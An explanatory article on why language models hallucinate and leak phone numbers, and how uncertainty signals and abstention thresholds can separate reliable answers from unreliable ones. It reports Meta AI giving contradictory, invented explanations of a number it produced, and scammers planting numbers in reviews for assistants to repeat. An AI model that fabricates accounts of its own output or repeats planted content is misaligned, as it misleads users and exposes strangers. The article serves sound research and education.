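# Telling reliable from unreliable answers in language models that also hallucinate and leak personal data

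## How one model produces sound answers, inventions and real people's details

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. These models run chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp. People use the assistants to look things up, work through problems and draft documents. Much of their output is correct, but some is false, and occasionally it includes a real person's phone number or address. All three kinds of output can sound alike because the same mechanism produces them.

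### How a model produces an answer

The mechanism works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare word, a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with score $z_i$, the probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

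The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The temperature, $T$, controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At ordinary settings, someone who asks the same question twice can therefore get different answers.

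The probability that a model produces a particular string is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive token. If each digit of an eleven-digit phone number is one token and the model gives every correct digit a probability of 0.99, the whole number comes out right about nine times in ten. If the model reliably produces only the first five digits and spreads its probability evenly over the other six, the user still sees eleven digits, but any particular ending comes out about once in a million tries.

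The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Predicting tokens well requires spelling, grammar, and many facts and patterns of argument, which is why the same process can produce sound reasoning. But the objective has no separate term for truth, so a false sentence in the collection counts as much as a true one. Where the collection has little on a subject, the model still gives some token the highest score. Some passages affect the internal numbers so strongly that the model can later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

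Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters or automatic checks score well, including solutions to mathematics and programming problems. This makes the model far more useful, but common scoring methods also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Many assistants use retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input. The model still produces tokens the same way, but the fetched text changes their probabilities. If the input includes a company's contact page, the phone number on that page becomes a very likely continuation, and the answer is about as reliable as the page.

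### Errors of fact and errors of reasoning

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material it was given. Some researchers dislike the word because it likens a program to a person who perceives things, but it is still widely used. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in dividing hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions that the user supplied.

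A summary that adds a true detail missing from the document is factually correct but unfaithful. An answer can also be faithful but false if the supplied text is wrong, and some people now plant false text deliberately. Cuthbertson (2026), in *AI gave me your number*, reports research by the security firm Aurascape on scammers who put their own phone numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases such as "official British Airways reservations number". An assistant that repeats such a comment is faithful to its source but gives the user a scammer's number.

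Errors of reasoning are a separate problem. Suppose a helpline is open from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and a user asks how many hours a week that is. The correct answer is 40. One reply gives the opening time as 8:00, counts nine hours a day, and multiplies by five to get 45. Every step is valid, but the opening time is wrong, so the total is too. Another reply gives the correct opening and closing times, but miscounts them as nine hours a day and then miscalculates five times nine as 40. The total is correct only because the two arithmetic errors cancel.

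Someone who checks only the arithmetic will pass the reply of 45 and fail the reply of 40, while someone who checks only the total will do the opposite. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps leading to it were sound, and sound steps are no evidence that the facts they started from were correct. A user who wants to rely on the method again for another helpline with different hours needs both correct facts and sound steps.

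### One question, three phone numbers

Suppose the user now asks for the helpline number itself. The model may give the right one, because the number appeared often in its training text or because retrieval has supplied the company's contact page. It may also give a number that belongs to nobody. Models easily learn the format of a phone number from examples, so digits that fit the format are likely continuations even when the model has no particular number to reproduce. Or it may give a stranger's number, either because made-up digits happen to be in service or because the number appeared in the training text or on a fetched page and the model attached it to the wrong name. An unused number wastes a little of the user's time, but a stranger's number can also bring unwanted calls to someone who had no part in the conversation.

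This happened in June 2025 to Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker who wanted to travel by train from Saddleworth to Manchester. He asked Meta AI in WhatsApp for the customer support number of the train company TransPennine Express and got the private number of James Gray, who lives in Oxfordshire, nearly 170 miles away. When Smethurst challenged the number, the explanation changed from reply to reply, according to *Meta's AI Is Handing Out Random Phone Numbers to Strangers*, an unsigned article that draws on The Guardian's interviews. The explanations were that the number came from "patterns", that it was fictional and belonged to no one, that it came from a database by mistake, and that it did not come from a database and was merely a string of digits in the format of a UK number.

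One of these explanations may be true, but none of them is evidence, because the assistant generated each one as a likely reply to a complaint, using the same process that had generated the number.

Meta's own statement is more useful. According to the article, a spokesperson told The Guardian that Gray's number was already public on his website and shared its first five digits with TransPennine Express's customer service number. The spokesperson also said Meta trains its AI on licensed and publicly available data, not on WhatsApp users' registered phone numbers or private conversations. Gray had received no calls from lost rail passengers, but he was still worried. "If it's generating my number could it generate my bank details?" he asked.

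The two facts in Meta's statement support different explanations. A number on a public website could have been in the model's training data or fetched by a web search. The five shared digits suggest instead that the model had the start of the right number and filled in the rest. A UK mobile number has eleven digits, so six were left to fill, and evenly spread guesses would hit Gray's number once in a million tries. That figure overstates the case against guessing, because any other stranger's number would have made the same news story. A better test is the share of working numbers with those first five digits that also appear on a public web page. If that share is small, copying is the likelier explanation. Without it, or Meta's own logs, the origin of the number remains unknown. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, also lists the case in its incident monitor. *Meta AI Chatbot on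 WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, whose summary is AI-generated, classes the event as a malfunction that breached a person's privacy and does not address where the digits came from.

Other cases look less like accidents because the same number comes up more than once. Futurism describes how Meta AI repeatedly gave strangers the number of Rob Price, a Business Insider reporter, for reasons that remained unclear. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, describes the case of Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. An angry customer of an online pharmacy messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund, then sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others contacted him about a laser treatment, a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes. He received at least eight such messages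 or calls between August and October 2026. Where he could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

Evenly spread guesses would almost never produce Fernando's number repeatedly, and chance is even less plausible when two companies' products both give it. Some fixed cause must make that number more likely. It could appear in the training text or on a web page that both assistants fetch. The models could also be guessing, but with high probabilities on certain sequences of digits, one of which happens to be Fernando's number. The repetition alone does not show which explanation is correct.

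In all of these cases the answer was wrong for the person who asked, and a more accurate assistant would have left the stranger alone. But accuracy doesn't protect the stranger when the question is about them. Suppose a man asks for the address of a former partner who has moved away from him, and the assistant gives it correctly. The answer would pass any fact check, and it would harm her because it is right. An invented address would be safer for her, though not for whoever lives there. Gizmodo (2026) similarly distinguishes odd mistakes with phone numbers, which it calls predictable given AI's error rate, from the more worrying prospect of chatbots giving out an ordinary person's real number. Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy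 Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Personal data here means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name linked to a phone number, even if it is public. Gray put his number on his own website, but he did not offer it to a train company's customers.

### Calibration, abstention and failure rate

People in different positions need to know different things about the same assistant. Smethurst had to decide whether to dial, so he needed to know which answers to trust and how to recognize them. A company that offers such a tool, or a regulator that permits it, has to decide how many failures are too many. Gray and Fernando didn't ask the assistants anything, and they are concerned with whose data the systems can expose and how it gets out. Three terms recur in attempts to answer these questions.

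Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a system gives a hundred answers 80% confidence each and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration describes the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give the user no reason to prefer one answer to another.

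Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Terven and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless.

The failure rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which the tool does not do what is required. Much depends on the last few words. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of trivia questions, with a second trained component that withheld the answers it scored as doubtful. The system answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Out of a thousand questions, that makes roughly 264 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 691 abstentions. If the requirement is that an answer on the screen be true, the failure rate is 14.5% of answers. If it is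 that a question should not lead to a false answer, the rate is 4.5% of questions. And if the tool is supposed to supply the right answer every time, it fails in nearly three quarters of its uses. (The automatic grading rejected some valid answers for their wording, so the true error counts may be a little lower.)

Figures on phone numbers need the same care. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, is based on 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", run across seven AI search tools. The agency first had to count how often the tools gave a number at all, since a tool that only sends the user to the bank's website never gives a wrong one. The questions also concerned brands in sectors such as finance, travel and healthcare, and the error rate could easily be higher for a local pharmacy with few web pages. A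 rate per question also counts each wrong number once, whether it is out of service or reaches Fernando for the eighth time.

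## The view that a model's own uncertainty can sort its answers

Smethurst could not see the probabilities that the model had assigned to the digits on his screen. These tend to be high for a memorised number and spread across different digits for a guessed one. Many researchers conclude from such differences that a model's own uncertainty, if someone checks it, can separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

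The argument starts with pretraining, which pushes a model's probabilities towards calibration because the model predicts text best when the probability it gives each token matches how often that token comes next. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with finding in 2022 that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers. Measuring a model's uncertainty requires no answer key, so it can cover questions whose answers the user has no way to check. A developer can also set a cut-off and withhold answers that are too uncertain.

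People who hold this view expect some errors to remain, but they hope false answers will usually come with lower confidence than true ones. The same paper cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that, under certain assumptions, even a calibrated model must give some probability to false facts.

Researchers usually measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The AUROC depends only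 on the order of the confidence scores, so halving all five would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83. It does not give the share of wrong answers among those a system shows, which also depends on how often the model errs and where the cut-off lies.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is a by-product of generating the answer. Perplexity condenses the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of an answer's $N$ tokens into one number:

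$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

Complete certainty gives a perplexity of 1. An eleven-digit phone number with a probability of 0.99 at every digit has a perplexity of 1.01. If the last six digits are instead uniform guesses among the ten possible digits, the perplexity rises to about 3.5. But because perplexity averages over all the digits, a number with one guessed digit and ten near-certain ones has a perplexity of only 1.24, although it will be wrong nine times in ten.

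Perplexity takes almost no compute, but users of a chat app never see the probabilities it is calculated from. Programmers who reach commercial models through a paid interface often can't see them either, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can instead run the answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and that the two models may have learned different things.

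*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four small open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 on question answering, depending on the model, and 0.66 to 0.83 on calls to software tools, but only 0.54 to 0.64 on summaries. One reason for the middling results is that perplexity mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to word it. A model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which raises the perplexity even though all three state the same fact.

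A variant called P(True) avoids some of this. The software puts the proposed answer back into the model's input, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". Terven and colleagues used it as the baseline for their answer selector. They calculated the raw probability as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", and adjusted it with two constants fitted to 500 answers already marked right or wrong. The method needs one extra short run of the model and the same access to probabilities. It scored 0.68 to 0.77 on question answering in the tests by Li and colleagues.

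### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Asking a model how sure it is, from 0 to 100, takes only a few tokens. But the reply is generated text like any other, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* treats a stated score as one noisy observation. It also cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence could outperform token probabilities in models trained as assistants. This may be because assistant training can distort token probabilities. That training can also damage stated confidence, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration gets worse after reinforcement learning.

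ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

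$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence every time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the leaders' advantage comes from being right more often, but the best stated confidence was still clearly informative. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Flash-Lite was one of the most recent models in the test, so its poor score is a reason not to assume that calibration improves with each release.

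Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89. A user who sees "98" therefore needs to know how accurate that model has been on that kind of task.

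On very hard tasks, a model's confidence estimates can be far too high but still useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10% of the problems. The selection rule probably widened the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates favors those whose chances the model overestimated. Still, the model tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved than to those it didn't, so the estimates helped rank the problems. A developer with enough past results could rescale such estimates, but an individual user usually can't.

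How stated confidence compares with token probabilities also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) used the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. On general-knowledge questions in African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two errors were about equal. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones in both English and the African languages. Li and colleagues also found that stated confidence ranked answers weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering. However, their models were much smaller than the ones in commercial assistants, and ConfidenceBench suggests that larger models do better.

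### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, a second try should often give a different guess. A user can test this by asking the same question several times, each time in a new chat, because an earlier answer in the same conversation becomes part of the model's input and makes repetition more likely. Users can compare short facts, such as phone numbers, by eye. Sentences are harder to compare because two replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

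Semantic entropy automates the comparison. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known version. The software samples several answers to one question, typically ten, at a temperature of 1. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model judges entailment with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" The software needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and it starts a new group if none match.

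Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups. If group $c$ has probability $P(c)$, then

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The full method computes $P(c)$ from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A discrete version uses the share of answers that fall in the group, so it works even when the model's maker hides the token probabilities.

Suppose the question is when a helpline opens, and of ten samples six mean 9:00, three mean 8:00 and one means 10:00. The entropy is

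$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in units called nats, which go with the natural logarithm. If all ten mean 9:00, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten mean different things, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded replies that all mean 9:00 would also score 2.30.

The result measures only how much the answers disagree. It would still be 0.90 if six answers had meant 8:00 and three 9:00, and it would be 0 if every sample repeated the same error. Small samples can also mislead. If the model's true probabilities for those three opening times are 60%, 30% and 10%, three answers will all match about 24% of the time, while ten will all match less than 1% of the time.

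Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that contained the answers to provoke errors. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needed no training, which was a large part of its appeal.

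The team also adapted the method to paragraphs. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the text into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. The discrete version of the method performed better than both asking the model directly about each claim and using an adapted P(True).

The team limited its claim to what it calls confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Outside researchers stressed the same limit, including Karin Verspoor of RMIT University, who said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that "this particular paper only covers one little corner of this space." The grouping step also makes errors. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about the launch of a television service, and so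 marked a sound answer as doubtful.

Later tests have produced a wide range of results, but the method still works on short trivia questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88 on four newer small models. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on five datasets with Falcon-7B, one of the smaller models in the family that the original study used. The discrete version scored within about 0.01 of the standard version on each dataset.

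Semantic entropy does much worse in other tests. Li and colleagues got only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics. They drew five samples instead of ten, which may account for part of the drop. The mathematics answers also included written-out working, so two correct solutions that take different steps may not entail each other. On the same mathematics samples, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer, scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Disagreement between answers was therefore informative, and grouping them by meaning seems to have lost some of that information. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark and 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features.

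The other objection is the extra computation, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts at five to ten times that of a single answer. A patient user can wait longer for one important fact, but a company that answers millions of questions a day may not want to pay for that computation on every one.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

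$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The labels are expensive, but once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. It needs access to the model's internals, so users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't attach one, though the companies that run them can.

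Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They prompted open models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each of these items by web search and label it as supported or not. They trained the probes to predict these labels at every token. An item's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last two digits of a year. One version of the probe reads the model without changing it, while the LoRA probe also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers, which improves detection but can slightly alter what the model writes.

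The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model Obeso and colleagues tested:

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical questions, so the results in those columns suggest that the probes detect something more general than an invented name. They also worked on text from other models, though their scores usually fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Someone without access to a closed model's internals could therefore check its answer by running it through an open model that has a probe, but all the probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones.

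On long answers, the best probes still caught only about 70% of invented items when they wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 80 real items and 20 invented ones, they would correctly flag 14 inventions, miss 6 and raise 8 false alarms. The team also had the system stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a limit, but any meaningful reduction in errors lost about half of the correct answers. The labels are imperfect too, as Claude's matched a human checker's in 84% of 50 cases. The probes also target invented items, whereas many errors attach a real item to the wrong thing. For example, James Gray's phone number was real but was presented as a train company's.

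Other comparisons give probes qualified support. Li and colleagues found that the best detectors on question answering were mostly probes, with AUROCs up to 0.82, and one reached 0.93 on calls to software tools. But some methods with the same access to activations did little better than chance. Phillips and colleagues found that a probe beat semantic entropy on one of their four models, did worse on two and tied on the fourth. Combining the probe with semantic entropy usually worked better than semantic entropy alone, because the two signals overlapped only moderately.

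Perhaps the best evidence for the view as a whole comes from work on questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of such questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". Whether this margin was positive correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

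The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' scores carried information about which questions were unanswerable. But on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, and the models often answered anyway.

To find out why, the team attached an adjustable gate to each component of the models and trained the gates to widen the gap between the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate, and noted which gates resisted. The team calls the components with resistant gates, a median of 5.2% of the total, the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The components that push towards answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push. Amplifying these later components cut by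 about a third the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 41.5%.

Probing the circuit's components worked better than amplifying the circuit. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.864 and chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margin. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. The probe also beat the margin on two datasets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy did poorly on the main benchmarks, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. These results concern unanswerable questions, so the probe might help when a user requests a number that the supplied documents don't contain. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so it is unknown whether the probe would help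 with a misremembered number.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Even when uncertainty ranks answers well, a developer must still choose a cut-off. Picking one that gave few errors in a trial is risky, because if many cut-offs are tried, some will look good by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that allows for this and accepts any uncertainty score.

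The developer first chooses a target error rate $\alpha$, a tolerable probability $\delta$ that the procedure will fail, and a list of $K$ candidate cut-offs. The model then answers a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, and the developer marks each reply right or wrong. For each cut-off, let $n$ be the number of replies it would accept and $\hat{R}$ the share of those that are wrong. An upper limit on the true error rate is

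$$B = \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The developer uses the most permissive cut-off for which $B$ is at most $\alpha$. Suppose the target $\alpha$ is 10%, $\delta$ is 5% and there are 20 candidates. A cut-off that accepts 500 replies, 20 of them wrong, has an observed error rate of 4% and an upper limit $B$ of 11.7%, so it fails. With 1,000 accepted replies and 40 errors, the limit is 9.5%, so it passes. This formula is simple but cautious. The paper also offers an exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which lowers the first limit to about 7%. If no cut-off passes, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable.

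The proof requires the developer to fix the candidates in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. The algorithm printed in the paper instead takes its candidates from the calibration scores and uses all of $\delta$ for each, so anyone who implements it as printed does not get the theorem's guarantee.

Conformal prediction, an older family of methods, offers a related guarantee. It usually returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This is awkward for free text, where a right answer can take many forms. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice of whether to answer. For example, the developer sorts the uncertainty scores of 999 calibration questions and sets the cut-off at the 800th smallest. If the next question resembles the others, its score is equally likely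 to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the system has an 80% chance of answering it.

A second step puts a lower limit on how often those answers are right. If 60% of all calibration answers were right, and the cut-off keeps 80% of all answers and at least 90% of the right ones, the limit is about $0.9 \times 0.6 / 0.8$, or 67%. This guarantee makes the error rate predictable but doesn't improve the signal. A better signal would keep more of the right answers and so raise the limit. Xu and colleagues used a signal drawn from the model's activations and beat the other methods they tried, but on average across six datasets, 25% of the answers given were still wrong.

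Phillips and colleagues set cut-offs on a model's uncertainty to hit target error rates on a calibration set, without a safety margin, and then measured the errors on new questions. For one model on biomedical questions, cut-offs based on entropy left error rates well above the strict targets. Adding a probe brought the rates much closer to the targets.

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration questions and the future ones must be like random draws from the same pool, with the model and its settings unchanged. The guarantees also limit only the average error rate across all accepted answers, not the rate for each type of question. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers concern large firms and 2% of these are wrong, while the other 10% concern local shops and 40% of these are wrong. The overall error rate is 5.8%, which meets a 10% target, but someone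 who asks only about local shops faces an error rate of 40%.

If the developer updates the model, adds retrieval or attracts users with different questions, the assumption fails and the developer has to calibrate again. Terven and colleagues tested the effect of different questions, though their method carried no formal guarantee. They calibrated their selector on trivia questions and then applied it unchanged to questions that people had typed into Google. Their scoring rule rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave zero for abstaining. The selector's average score on the Google questions was below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

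## Training and grading models to say "I don't know"

The cut-offs described so far are applied outside the model, by software that measures the model's uncertainty and withholds some of its answers. A model can also abstain by itself, but most models do so too rarely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this is because pretraining produces false statements for statistical reasons, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

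In November 2025 the team asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. The article's preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), includes a prompt that asked an open model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. The model gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

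### From writing text to judging it

False statements in the training text cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if all the text were true. Their proof links writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a judge, and if the judge does badly, the model must also write errors.

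Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. Half the time the judge sees a valid text drawn from the same source as the training data, and half the time it sees an error picked uniformly at random. It accepts a text if the language model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts it misjudges, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model itself writes an error, then

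$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the judge's test, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The valid texts that the judge rejects have some total probability in the training source. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability to all the texts that the judge rejects, valid or not, and $\delta$ measures any mismatch. The model gives each valid text among them at most $1/|E|$, so it gives them at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. The rest must go to errors.

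Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday never appears in its training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Because the model has no information about the date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365, just under the judge's cut-off of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date and is wrong half the time, whenever the date is valid. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

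The $\delta$ term limits what the theorem implies for finished assistants. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts with their total probability in the training source. This is a kind of calibration, but it differs from the match between stated confidence and success. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, just as it pushes token probabilities towards calibration. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's $\delta$ is large. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, but to avoid it, later training has to move the model away from the statistics of its training text. After that training, an assistant can still state its confidence accurately.

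### Facts that appear only once

How many errors should pretraining leave? Kalai and colleagues answer this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains $N$ statements of such facts, and a share $sr$ of them concern a fact that appears exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

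where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The article's short version is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a good approximation for very large collections. With 100 million statements and a $\delta$ of zero, the formula gives 18.0%, but with one million it gives only 7.7%.

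The result uses facts seen only once to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. It does not mean that a model forgets what it has seen once. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and naturalists can use it too: if a fifth of the birds in a large survey belong to species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text, and the model can only guess those. The article also proves that a calibrated model can come close to this error rate, so the bound can't be much improved.

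Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. A local pharmacy's phone number may appear on a single page, and many similar numbers don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted relationship.

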